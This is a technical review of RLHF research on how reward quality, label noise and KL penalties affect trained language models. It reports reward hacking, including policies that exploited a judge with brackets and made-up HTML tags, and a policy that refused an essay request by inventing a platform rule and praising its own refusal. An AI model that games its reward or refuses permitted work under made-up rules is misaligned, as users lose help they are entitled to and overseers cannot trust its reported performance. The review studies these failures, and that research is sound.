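The reward depended only on an answer's length relative to a target, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A WebGPT answer of 78 tokens earned 0.5 and one of 156 tokens earned 1, even if it was nonsense. The experiments used this reward with and without the KL penalty. A control that involved no training kept the longest of eight answers sampled from the supervised model.

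Simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models of the time, compared each system's answers to 500 prompts with the supervised model's answers. The table gives each system's win rate and, in parentheses, its gain over 50% as a percentage of the learned reward's gain.

| Dataset | Learned reward | Length only | Length only, no KL penalty | Longest of eight, no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% (75%) | 53% (38%) | 48% (−25%) |
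| Stack | 58% | 59% (113%) | 58% (100%) | 57% (88%) |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% (108%) | 51% (8%) | 52% (15%) |

With a KL penalty, a reward based only on token count reproduced most or all of the measured benefit of a learned reward. Removing the penalty made a clear difference only on RLCD. The three-point drop on WebGPT could be chance, because a win rate from 500 comparisons has a margin of error of about four points. For the same reason, the share of the benefit that token count reproduced is only a rough estimate.

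Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL term allows a policy to learn good habits from a crude reward. A policy can lengthen its answers by repeating itself, but the supervised model rarely writes that way, so repetition incurs a larger penalty than adding relevant detail.

The objective's exact optimum supports only part of this explanation. Answers of equal length earn equal rewards, so they keep the same odds relative to each other as in the supervised model. The optimal policy is therefore the supervised model with a different mix of lengths, and its 100-token answers are no better than the supervised model's. Keeping the longest of eight samples also changes only the mix of lengths. Yet on RLCD the trained policy won 64% of comparisons with answers averaging 98 tokens, while the longest of eight won 52% with an average of 117. The spread of lengths may account for some of that gap,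 since an overlong answer can be worse than a medium one. The rest would have to come from how the network generalized during training, which the objective doesn't describe.

The failure without a penalty on RLCD also looks unlike ordinary over-optimization. The policy's answers averaged 163 tokens, a length that earns a reward of only 0.64, whereas a policy exploiting the formula would have stopped near the target of 120. The penalty may have helped mainly by keeping training stable. The runs without it still had implicit anchors, because Singhal and colleagues trained low-rank updates for only about 150 to 200 steps. These could explain why removing the penalty did no harm on Stack.

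Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that simulated judges may favor long answers. On Stack, this bias could account for nearly the whole result, since picking the longest of eight answers did almost as well as any training. On the other two datasets, picking the longest answer gained little or nothing, so the bias doesn't explain why the trained policies won there.

A more basic limit is that the two rewards were not very different. The learned reward models agreed with held-out preferences 61.5% of the time on WebGPT, 70% on Stack and 80% on RLCD. Always choosing the longer answer would have scored 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1%. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the learned score's correlation with length averaged between 0.55 and 0.72. The experiment replaced a mediocre reward with one of its main components, so the similar results are weak evidence that anchoring to the base model produced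 the improvement. Length also would not have been a good substitute for every learned reward, since a reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained for harmlessness slightly preferred shorter answers.

Two further experiments suggest that the reward still mattered. In the first, tripling the KL coefficient to 0.12 produced policies that won only 43% to 45% of comparisons against the standard PPO policies. The supervised models won 37% to 42% before PPO, so the stronger anchor removed much of the improvement from PPO. On RLCD, the more tightly anchored policy wrote answers as long as the standard policy's and still lost, so it lost for some reason other than length. The second experiment balanced the Stack preference data so that longer answers did not win more often than shorter ones. The resulting policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the supervised model's, and beat the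 standard policy's 57% of the time.

### Accuracy and reward variance

The balanced Stack reward model produced a better policy than the original, even though it agreed with held-out preferences only 61.9% of the time, against 70% for the original. Researchers usually grade reward models by accuracy, the share of response pairs that a model ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why accuracy can be a poor predictor of how good the resulting policy will be.

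A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it orders responses. If the order is right, scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 for three responses are as accurate as scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, but a policy learns much less from them because PPO adjusts it only slightly when the sampled responses earn nearly equal rewards. Razin and colleagues therefore consider the reward variance, which is the variance of the reward over the current policy's responses to a prompt. It depends on the policy as well as the reward model.

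They prove that the time needed to raise average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3)

where V is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the training reward. A small gradient at the start would not be enough to prove it, because the gradient might grow quickly. The proof shows that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives are small too, so the policy cannot leave the flat region fast.

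Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow if the model gives nearly equal scores to all the responses the policy is likely to produce. But training can be fast with a reward model that misranks almost every pair, if it scores one good and reasonably likely response far above everything else. The best reward model for one starting policy may be a bad one for another. Razin and colleagues prove these results for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response.

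The covariance identity for tilted policies points the same way, since a reward with little spread has little covariance with quality.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and let an existing reward model called ArmoRM stand in for true preferences. They trained five reward models on its judgments. The training pairs came in varying proportions from the policy itself and from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses by other models. They added the true reward, and a compressed version of it that kept every ranking but separated the responses less. After they had put all the rewards on a common scale, the rewards had these properties (the table leaves out two of the five reward models):

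| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the prompts, the rise in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The compressed true reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards did, and for the first couple of passes a learned reward improved it more than the true reward did. These correlations were calculated from only six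 rewards, the five learned ones and the compressed one, which was built to show that an accurate reward can improve a policy slowly. Razin and colleagues also caution that accuracy doesn't always correlate negatively with improvement.

The order changed with longer training. Under the learned rewards, true quality leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained on more accurate rewards typically reached a given level of quality at a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy. This matters for the comparison with anchoring because a KL penalty limits how far a policy moves, not how many updates it takes. In a short run, a less accurate reward can produce a better policy by moving it faster. When the anchor limits the distance, accuracy determines how much the policy improves within that limit.

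High reward variance does not make up for low accuracy, either. Razin and colleagues also trained several starting models with four public reward models. The reward model that scored lowest on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, had the highest variance for every starting model. Training with it produced the largest increase in the reward being trained on, but not the largest increase in true quality.

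Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than the most accurate ones. They used T5, a family of small and by then old language models, to answer ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored the answers for relevance, factuality and completeness. Chen and colleagues saved each reward model at different points in its training, which gave them accuracies from 44% to 77%. On all three tasks, the best policy came from a reward model somewhere in the middle of the range.

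The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The models that judged the finished policies were right only 70% to 78% of the time, about as often as the best reward models used in training. Judges this inaccurate can easily misrank policies of similar quality, and picking the best of many runs favors lucky ones. The training code also stopped a run once its KL divergence passed a threshold, so runs with different rewards may have differed in length. If the effect is real, reward variance may explain part of it. For relevance and completeness, the rewards that trained the best policies varied more than those from the most accurate reward models, though for factuality they varied less.

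Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each reward model in turn as the true standard and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the substitute's accuracy with the share of the achievable improvement reached by the policy optimized against it. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Wen and colleagues call this relationship weak. A correlation of 0.61 is not especially low, but policies optimized against equally accurate reward models did differ considerably.

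Even a perfectly regular relationship would look flat near the top. Wen and colleagues work out the case in which a reward is true quality plus independent noise, both with normal distributions. They solve for accuracy numerically, but their integral has a simple form:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

where ρ is the correlation between reward and true quality. Accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% correspond to correlations of 0.31, 0.59, 0.81 and 0.95. For small departures from the reference model, the gain in quality at a given KL divergence is proportional to ρ. Raising accuracy from 60% to 70% should therefore increase the gain by 90%, while raising it from 80% to 90% should add only 18%. A comparison among fairly good reward models can show little effect of accuracy without any help from the anchor.

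### Flipping preference labels

Flipping labels at random gives experimenters direct control over errors in the data. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO after flipping 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels. GPT-4 compared its responses with the target responses from supervised fine-tuning. Counting a tie as half a win, the win rates were:

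| Task | 0% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | 86.0% | 83.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmless dialogue | 71.0% | 69.5% | 76.0% |
| Summarizing Reddit posts | 68.5% | 56.0% | 46.5% |

Flipping labels hardly hurt the dialogue results, but the summarizer lost its entire advantage. The harmlessness score was highest with 40% of the labels flipped, which more likely reflects noise in a test of 300 prompts than a benefit from bad labels.

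Other experiments with flipped preference labels show a similar range of effects. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), DPO's average win rate over ten runs on Anthropic's dialogue data was 84.5% with no labels flipped, 81.8% with 20% flipped and 79.6% with 40% flipped. On UltraFeedback it fell from 60.3% to 58.3% and 55.5%. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports that DPO won 83.0% of comparisons against Google's PaLM 2-L on a planning task with 10% of labels flipped and 79.6% with 30% flipped. The supervised model won 47.7%, so tripling the errors removed only about a tenth of DPO's improvement over it. *ROPO* (2024), which proposes a more robust alternative to DPO, found larger drops for DPO, of up to 14.4 points with 20% of labels flipped. In its experiments, a second or third pass through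 the noisy data usually made DPO worse.

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) measured how performance changes as the share of wrong preference labels rises to 50%. The experiments used a 770-million-parameter T5 model and took the correct labels from a much larger reward model. Below 30% noise, ten more percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate against the supervised model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. DPO still beat the supervised model at 45% noise but did worse than it at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

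This curve makes sense once one works out what random flips do to the reward. Suppose people prefer one response with probability p, and a fraction ε of the labels flip. The data then show a preference of

(1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p) = 1/2 + (1 − 2ε) · (p − 1/2)

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when preference labels are flipped at random, the DPO optimum fits the weakened preferences. A true preference of 90% becomes 74% with 20% of labels flipped and 58% with 40% flipped. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05 and then to 0.32, but keeps its sign. For this pair, flipping 20% of the labels has the same effect on the optimum as raising β from 0.1 to 0.21, and flipping 40% is equivalent to raising it to 0.68. With unlimited data, then, random flips keep the policy closer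 to the reference model rather than pushing it toward the wrong response.

Flipped labels also make preferences harder to estimate from limited data. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) correct the DPO loss for a known flip rate ε and prove an error bound proportional to 1/((1 − 2ε)√n), where n is the number of comparisons. By that bound, training with 40% of labels flipped takes 25 times as many comparisons as training with clean labels to guarantee the same error. Sampling error would also explain the loss to the reference model at a 50% flip rate. The ideal DPO policy at that rate is the reference model, which would win exactly half the time, but a real run fits accidental patterns in the labels.

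The label error rate is a poor measure of how wrong the reward is. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 20% of Anthropic's dialogue labels, their reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs fell only from 68.1% to 66.5%, and at 40% it fell to 60.0%. On a cleaner dataset, Skywork-Reward, accuracy on RewardBench dropped much further, from 83.9% to 69.4% with 20% of labels flipped and 60.6% with 40% flipped.

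PPO may be more sensitive to label noise than DPO, because it keeps searching for responses that the reward model overrates. Zhang and colleagues trained one policy on a reward model with clean labels and another on a reward model with 30% of its labels flipped. The first policy had a win rate of 74.3%, and the second had a win rate of 48.7%. Under the noisy reward, true quality began to decline late in training and the policy moved further from the reference model, despite a KL penalty of 0.05.

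### Whether the anchor explains the tolerance

Gao and colleagues found that increasing the KL penalty's coefficient, β, generally didn't help training on noisy labels and in some cases lowered the win rate. A larger β should have helped if the KL penalty were the reason that policies tolerate poor rewards. Random flips weaken the preferences, which already keeps the optimum too close to the reference model, and a larger β keeps it closer still.

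The results from Wen and colleagues don't suggest that anchoring makes the reward model's accuracy unimportant, although a protective penalty should make it matter less. When they varied the penalty in PPO, the rank correlation between accuracy and policy performance was 0.48 without a penalty, 0.67 at a coefficient of 0.05 and 0.63 at 0.10. The increase may not be real, since their main experiment had found a correlation of 0.61 without a penalty. They think a moderate penalty makes PPO more stable and its results therefore more predictable.

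Win rates can also make the loss from a worse reward look smaller than it is, because they bunch together near 100% when the opponent is weak. On helpful dialogue, flipping 40% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate from 86.0% to 78.5%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these win rates imply quality advantages over the opponent of 1.82 and 1.30, so the policy lost 29% of its advantage while its win rate fell by 7.5 points.

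Most of these experiments also made the reward worse without reversing it. Random flips leave the average preference correct until half the labels are flipped, and longer answers were somewhat better on all three of Singhal's datasets. Systematic errors are a harder test. Zhang and colleagues sorted dialogue preferences by how well a reward model could learn them, then trained new reward models on selected halves of the data. The hardest half included pairs whose labels looked plainly wrong, such as one that favored instructions for stealing a neighbor's jewelry over a refusal. Another half contained pairs on which the model's loss kept fluctuating. Counting ties as half a win, PPO policies won 59.6% of helpfulness comparisons with the easily learned half, 53.5% with all the data, 45.2% with the hardest half and 39.0% with the fluctuating half. The halves were the same size and the PPO procedure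 did not change, so the choice of preference pairs moved the result by about 20 points.

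## Changing the strength of the KL penalty

Varying or removing the KL penalty most directly shows what the explicit anchor contributes. With learned rewards, the penalty has sometimes worked no better than stopping training earlier, and at common strengths it has failed to prevent reward hacking in a long training run. When accurate checkers supply the reward, developers can often leave the penalty out. It makes the largest difference when the policy can learn to exploit the reward during the run and nothing else prevents that.

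### True quality and distance from the starting model

Collecting enough human judgments to track over-optimization would be too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of human judges. They treated the scores of this "gold" model, a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, as true quality. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used those labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then took GPT-3 policies that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, optimized them against a proxy, and measured how the gold score changed.

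They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting model. One formula fits the curves for best-of-n sampling and another fits those for PPO:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

PPO: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

Here a and b are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and the starting model's score is zero. Roughly, a measures how much quality the policy gains by moving and b how quickly that gain wears off. The PPO curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero where log d = a/b. By the formula, then, a policy has lost everything it gained once its KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times what it was at the peak. (The PPO formula fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.)

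Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples (a divergence of about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats).

Larger proxy reward models lowered b in the PPO formula and left a almost unchanged. A better reward model therefore gave similar early progress but let the policy move much further from the base model before quality fell. If a/b rises from 2 to 3, for example, the KL divergence at which quality peaks rises from about 7 nats to about 55. How strongly a policy needs to be anchored depends heavily on how good its reward is.

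None of those PPO runs used a KL penalty. In a separate experiment, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, Gao and colleagues added the penalty to the reward at several strengths. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller distance from its starting point, but the gold score still depended only on that distance, with no measurable gain over an unpenalized policy that had moved equally far. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between training reward and true quality.

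An idealized version of training shows why a penalty can amount to early stopping. Suppose each update multiplies every response's probability by exp(η · r), where η is the step size, and then rescales. After N updates the policy is

π_ref(y) · exp(N · η · r(y)) / Z

which is the exact optimum for β = 1/(Nη). Stopping after 100 updates with η = 0.1 gives the same policy as full optimization with β = 0.1. PPO on a neural network follows this path only roughly, but the resemblance explains how the two could trace the same curve.

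Distance from the starting model still matters, since quality fell when policies moved too far from it, but the penalty was only one of the ways to limit that distance. Stopping early at the right moment and choosing β well both require a trustworthy measure of quality, which developers without a gold model may not have.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Their runs without a KL penalty were still anchored, because PPO keeps each update near a recent policy, which also slowed the drift from the starting model. They could not explain why this constraint seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty did.

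Including the reference model in the loss doesn't prevent over-optimization either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the PPO formula to methods such as DPO, measuring quality by GPT-4 win rates. The formula's typical error is half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

### A language model as the judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the gold-model design with more recent models. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores and used these as judges in GRPO runs of up to 1,200 steps. When the small judges scored answers without reasoning first, every policy ended in severe reward hacking. Most policies reached the maximum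 score from the training judge while their scores from the gold judge fell. Using a larger training judge delayed this decline but did not prevent it.

To see whether a KL penalty would help, they used the largest of these judges, with 14 billion parameters, to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. They report similar reward hacking at every setting, as measured by the gold judge.

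Even β = 0.1 is a weak penalty here. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, so two responses whose rewards differ by one standard deviation end up 1 apart. At the exact optimum for β = 0.1, the odds of the better-scoring response over the other are e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times what they were in the starting model. With β = 1, the factor would be 2.7. Liu and colleagues give judge scores for these runs but not KL divergences, so it is unclear whether any of the penalties kept its policy much closer to the starting model. Their sweep is good evidence against relying on the usual penalty weights, but weak evidence about the effect of a much tighter anchor.

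Judges that reasoned before scoring only appeared to solve the problem. Policies trained on them earned high gold scores, but the Llama policy did so with answers that exploited the gold judge. Asked for an essay on good habits, it refused, invented a platform rule against writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge rewarded this, and a different judge, GPT-4.1, preferred the policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative writing benchmark. These runs had no KL penalty, and the sweep of penalty strengths covered only the judge that did not reason. Fake refusals are presumably very rare in the starting model's answers, so a strong penalty ought to suppress them.

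The episode also shows a weakness of the gold-model design. Success is measured by agreement with the gold model, so a bad answer counts as a success if both the reward model and the gold model score it highly. Gao and his co-authors had named the mismatch between gold labels and what people want as their main limitation.

### Regularizing the gradient instead

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to protect the policy without tying it to a reference model. They replace the KL term with a charge on the gradient:

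maximize: J − γ · ‖∇J‖²

J is the average training reward as a function of the policy's weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is large where a small change in the weights would change the reward a lot, so the penalty steers training toward flat regions, where the reward stays high under small changes.

Their argument for flatness is that sharp peaks in the reward are probably mistakes. Take two very similar responses whose true quality can differ by at most m. If their rewards differ by more than K, and K is larger than m, the reward must be wrong about the pair. Let P be the share of such pairs among the policy's responses. Ackermann and his co-authors prove that the reward model's average loss on those responses exceeds the loss of a perfect reward by at least

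2 · (σ(K) − σ(m))² · P

With K = 3, m = 0.5 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.022. A flat maximum limits how many such pairs the policy produces. The proof treats responses as points in a continuous space, so for text it is a motivation rather than a guarantee. It also doesn't cover rewards that are wrong over a broad, flat region. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the related point that when a checker accepts some wrong answers, neither the KL penalty nor gradient regularization contains information about which accepted answers are correct.

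For the main RLHF test, Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. They used GPT-4.1 nano to provide the preferences and to judge the trained policies' answers against reference answers. The researchers tuned the strength of each method for each model size and used early stopping throughout.

| Model size | Supervised model | No regularization | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient regularization |
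|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularization performed best at every size. The KL penalty also beat no regularization at every size, even though the unregularized runs used early stopping too. This doesn't fit the 2022 finding that a penalty is equivalent to early stopping. One possible reason is that these runs made only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect and removing the KL penalty left fewer anchors than it had in the earlier PPO runs. Another is that the penalized runs had one more setting to tune.

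The reference resets in the table keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the frozen reference model with the current policy. If each round reaches its exact optimum, this only weakens the penalty. The first round produces a policy proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), and the second, which uses that policy as its reference, produces one proportional to π_ref · exp(2r/β). After i rounds, the optimum is the same as for a single run with β/i, so a smaller β would work as well if only the optimum mattered.

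On the TL;DR summarization task, Ackermann and his co-authors used a gold reward model and found no fixed β that matched resets for Pythia 1B, a small open model. They attribute the difference to what happens between resets. Just after a reset, the reward climbs quickly and the gradient norm jumps. If training continues after the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks, the policy settles in a flatter region, and the reward model's loss on the policy's own responses falls. The next round then starts from a policy whose responses the reward model scores more accurately.

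Resets raised the win rate on TL;DR from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B and from 54.1% to 70.2% for Qwen 2.5 0.5B. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the win rate was about the same with resets (82.0%) as without (82.5%), and on AlpacaFarm resets did no better overall than an ordinary KL penalty. The explanation of why resets help is plausible, but the evidence for it is mainly that several quantities fall together during training.

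The more important result for the question of anchoring is that gradient regularization protects the policy without requiring it to stay near the base model. PET, which corrects the reward model's overestimates, does the same.

### Checkable rewards

When a program checks the answers, many developers leave out the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues say the usual reason is to let the policy move further from the base model, and they cite the 2025 reports on GLM-4.5 and OLMo, two families of open models, as examples. They also cite the Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which kept the penalty for stability. Liu and his co-authors dropped it when they trained their reasoning judges on known scores, because it brought no improvement.

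If the checker is accurate, the formula for the optimum suggests that a penalty of ordinary strength should reduce final accuracy only slightly. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the optimal policy multiplies the base model's odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). If the base model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, the optimal policy does so 76% of the time at β = 0.3 and more than 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1. If a penalty of 0.1 or less lowers accuracy in practice, the cause is more likely to be slower training than a worse optimum.

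Some KL penalties are so small that comparing them with β = 0 tests almost nothing about anchoring. In *Self-Aligned Reward*, Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used β = 0.001 to train Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. The training raised the model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 41.5% to 53.4%. At this β, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰.

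A strong penalty can do real damage when the checker accepts some wrong answers. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) showed this with a model small enough that every probability can be computed exactly. The model, a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, answers each of 64 single-digit multiplication questions with one of 100 two-digit strings. For each question, the checker accepts the right answer and one wrong one. Supervised training deliberately taught the base model to sometimes give each of these answers. It gave the right answer 44% of the time, and about 13% of its accepted answers were wrong, averaged over questions.

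The right answer and the accepted wrong answer receive the same reward, so at the exact optimum the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the base model. The wrong answer's share of their combined probability therefore stays at 13% for every β, and accuracy cannot exceed about 87%.

Real training departs from that optimum because all the questions share one set of weights. Suppose the checker accepts a particular wrong answer on a share u of the questions, and the policy passes the checker at an overall rate V. An accepting question pushes the wrong answer up in proportion to 1 − V, because its reward beats the average by that much. A rejecting question pushes it down in proportion to V. If the questions influence one another equally and the wrong answer is equally likely on all of them, the net push is proportional to

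u · (1 − V) − (1 − u) · V = u − V

A wrong answer therefore loses probability if it is accepted for few questions and gains probability if it is accepted for most. V rises during training, so a wrong answer can gain probability at first and lose it later. Li and colleagues stress that the formula covers only one of several effects of similar size, so it indicates a direction but doesn't predict the final outcome.

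When each wrong answer worked on just one question, training without a KL penalty cut the wrong share from the base model's 13% to 2.5%. Raising β to 0.3 brought the share back to 13% and lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821, because the penalty preserved the base model's mistakes along with the rest of its behavior.

When the reward accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 questions, the same sharing of weights did harm. That answer's share rose by 66 percentage points under GRPO and reached 100% under plain gradient descent. Returning to the base model's mix would have been a great improvement. Li and his co-authors conclude that a KL penalty helps only when the base model's mix of accepted answers is better than the one training would reach.

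Two further experiments support their explanation. In the first, they gave every question its own copy of the network, and it no longer mattered how many questions accepted the same wrong answer. In the second, they repaired the checker in two ways that removed the same number of errors. Accuracy reached 98.7% when the checker stopped accepting the one shared wrong answer, and 90.9% when it stopped accepting the scattered ones. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points. So a checker's error rate poorly predicts how much harm its errors will do.

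The good result without a penalty also depends on the learning rate. At a rate ten times higher than the one selected for the main result, the policy learned to favor even wrong answers that worked on only one question, and accuracy fell to 27.5%. The model is tiny, and a "shared error" here means one identical string, whereas a language model could make the same kind of mistake in many different words.

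### Why sweeps are hard to compare

Two studies can report the same β and impose very different penalties, most simply because their rewards are on different scales. Han and his co-authors kept rewards on their original scale, while Liu and his co-authors divided theirs by the standard deviation within each group. Dividing this way also changes the penalty's effective strength during a run. If the standard deviation of a judge's scores shrinks from 2 points to 0.2 as the answers become more alike, the penalty becomes ten times weaker relative to the judge's points, even though β is the same.

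The way the code estimates the KL divergence matters too. Let q = π_ref(y) / π(y) for a response y that the policy has sampled. Two common estimates are

k₁ = −log q

k₃ = q − 1 − log q

The estimators k₁ and k₃ both average to KL(π ‖ π_ref), because q averages to 1 under the policy. Unlike k₁, k₃ is never negative on a single sample. DeepSeekMath used k₃ when it introduced GRPO.

An estimate of the KL divergence can be correct on average and still have the wrong effect on training, which depends on its gradient. If the code subtracts β · k₁ from the reward, as in classic RLHF, the penalty follows the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref), as intended. If the code instead puts k₁ in the loss and differentiates it directly on sampled responses, its gradient averages zero, so it does not restrain the policy. Used the same way, k₃ has the average gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence with its arguments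 swapped.

The swapped divergence penalizes rare exploits much less. Suppose an exploit has a probability of one in a million under the reference model and earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and β is 0.1. With the intended penalty, the optimal policy uses the exploit 2.2% of the time. With k₃ in the loss, the policy converges to using it about 90% of the time, because KL(π_ref ‖ π) mainly penalizes the policy for abandoning what the reference model does often and penalizes it very little for adopting something new. A real run would first have to sample the exploit, which might never happen at those odds.

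This difference could help explain why the sweeps on learned rewards gave conflicting results. In the 2022 experiment, the penalty was part of the reward and restrained the policy like early stopping. Liu and his co-authors put theirs in the loss. If their code used k₃, a weight of 0.1 protected against unusual answers even less than the formula for the standard optimum suggests.

Run length is another source of disagreement. Gao and his co-authors found that without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a run makes the divergence about four times as large. The policies that learned to write fake refusals improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before their gold scores rose sharply. When Ackermann and his co-authors trained on the MATH competition problems, accuracy on the hardest group of questions at step 250 was 15.2% without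 regularization and 15.4% with gradient regularization, a negligible difference. By step 1,000, accuracy had fallen to 14.3% without regularization and risen to 16.2% with it.

Studies also differ in which checkpoint of the policy they report. If researchers report the best checkpoint instead of the final one, they may leave out damage that a KL penalty would have prevented, which makes the penalty look less useful.

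### When the explicit penalty matters

Ackermann and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids most of these problems, because they varied only the source of the reward and the type of regularization. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K word problems using one of two rewards. The first came from a program that checked the answer and its format. The second replaced the correctness check with scores from a small language model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, that could see the true answer. The table gives accuracy on test questions.

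| Reward | Model size | Before training | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the program, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and barely changed the larger model's. With the judge, the larger model reached 55.5% with the penalty but collapsed to 1.9% without it. Policies trained without the penalty had learned to exploit the judge by writing piles of brackets and made-up HTML tags. The penalty also raised the smaller model's score with the judge by 3.5 points, but that is within the variation between its three runs.

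The larger model's results also allow a rough comparison of anchor and reward. When the judge supplied the reward, adding the penalty raised the final score by 54 points. Without the penalty, the policy finished about 36 points below the starting model, and with it, about 18 points above. Training on the program's reward with no penalty gave a policy 17 points better than the one trained on the judge's reward with the penalty. The penalty kept a bad reward from ruining the model, but it did not make that reward as useful as an accurate one.

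The explicit penalty therefore matters when the reward has a flaw that the policy can learn to exploit before the run ends. This also fits the earlier results. Removing the penalty ruined the policy trained on an ordinary reward model in the PET experiments, but it did no harm on technical questions in the short, low-rank runs that rewarded only length.

A KL penalty is less useful when the checker is accurate, when developers have a trustworthy score for deciding when to stop training, or when training needs to change the base model's mix of answers. Even then, a successful run at β = 0 shows only that the policy did not need the explicit penalty, because implicit anchors to the base model remain.

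## Random and wrong rewards in training on checkable answers

Training on random rewards helps separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the implicit anchors that remain without a KL penalty. Some models have improved greatly on mathematics benchmarks when trained this way. These gains show a lot about what the models could already do, but less about anchoring than they first seem to.

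### Five rewards for one model

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, worked mainly with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba had specialized for mathematics. They trained it with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a public collection of mathematics questions with known answers, and changed only the rule that decides whether a response earns 1 or 0. The main test was MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, on which the model started at 49.4%. These are the gains after 300 training steps, with each one's share of the gain from correct answers:

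| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain in points | Share of the correct-reward gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the known answer | 29.1 | 100% |
| Majority vote | Matching the most common of 64 answers from the starting model | 27.1 | 93% |
| Wrong label | Matching a majority answer that is wrong | 24.1 | 83% |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 | 74% |
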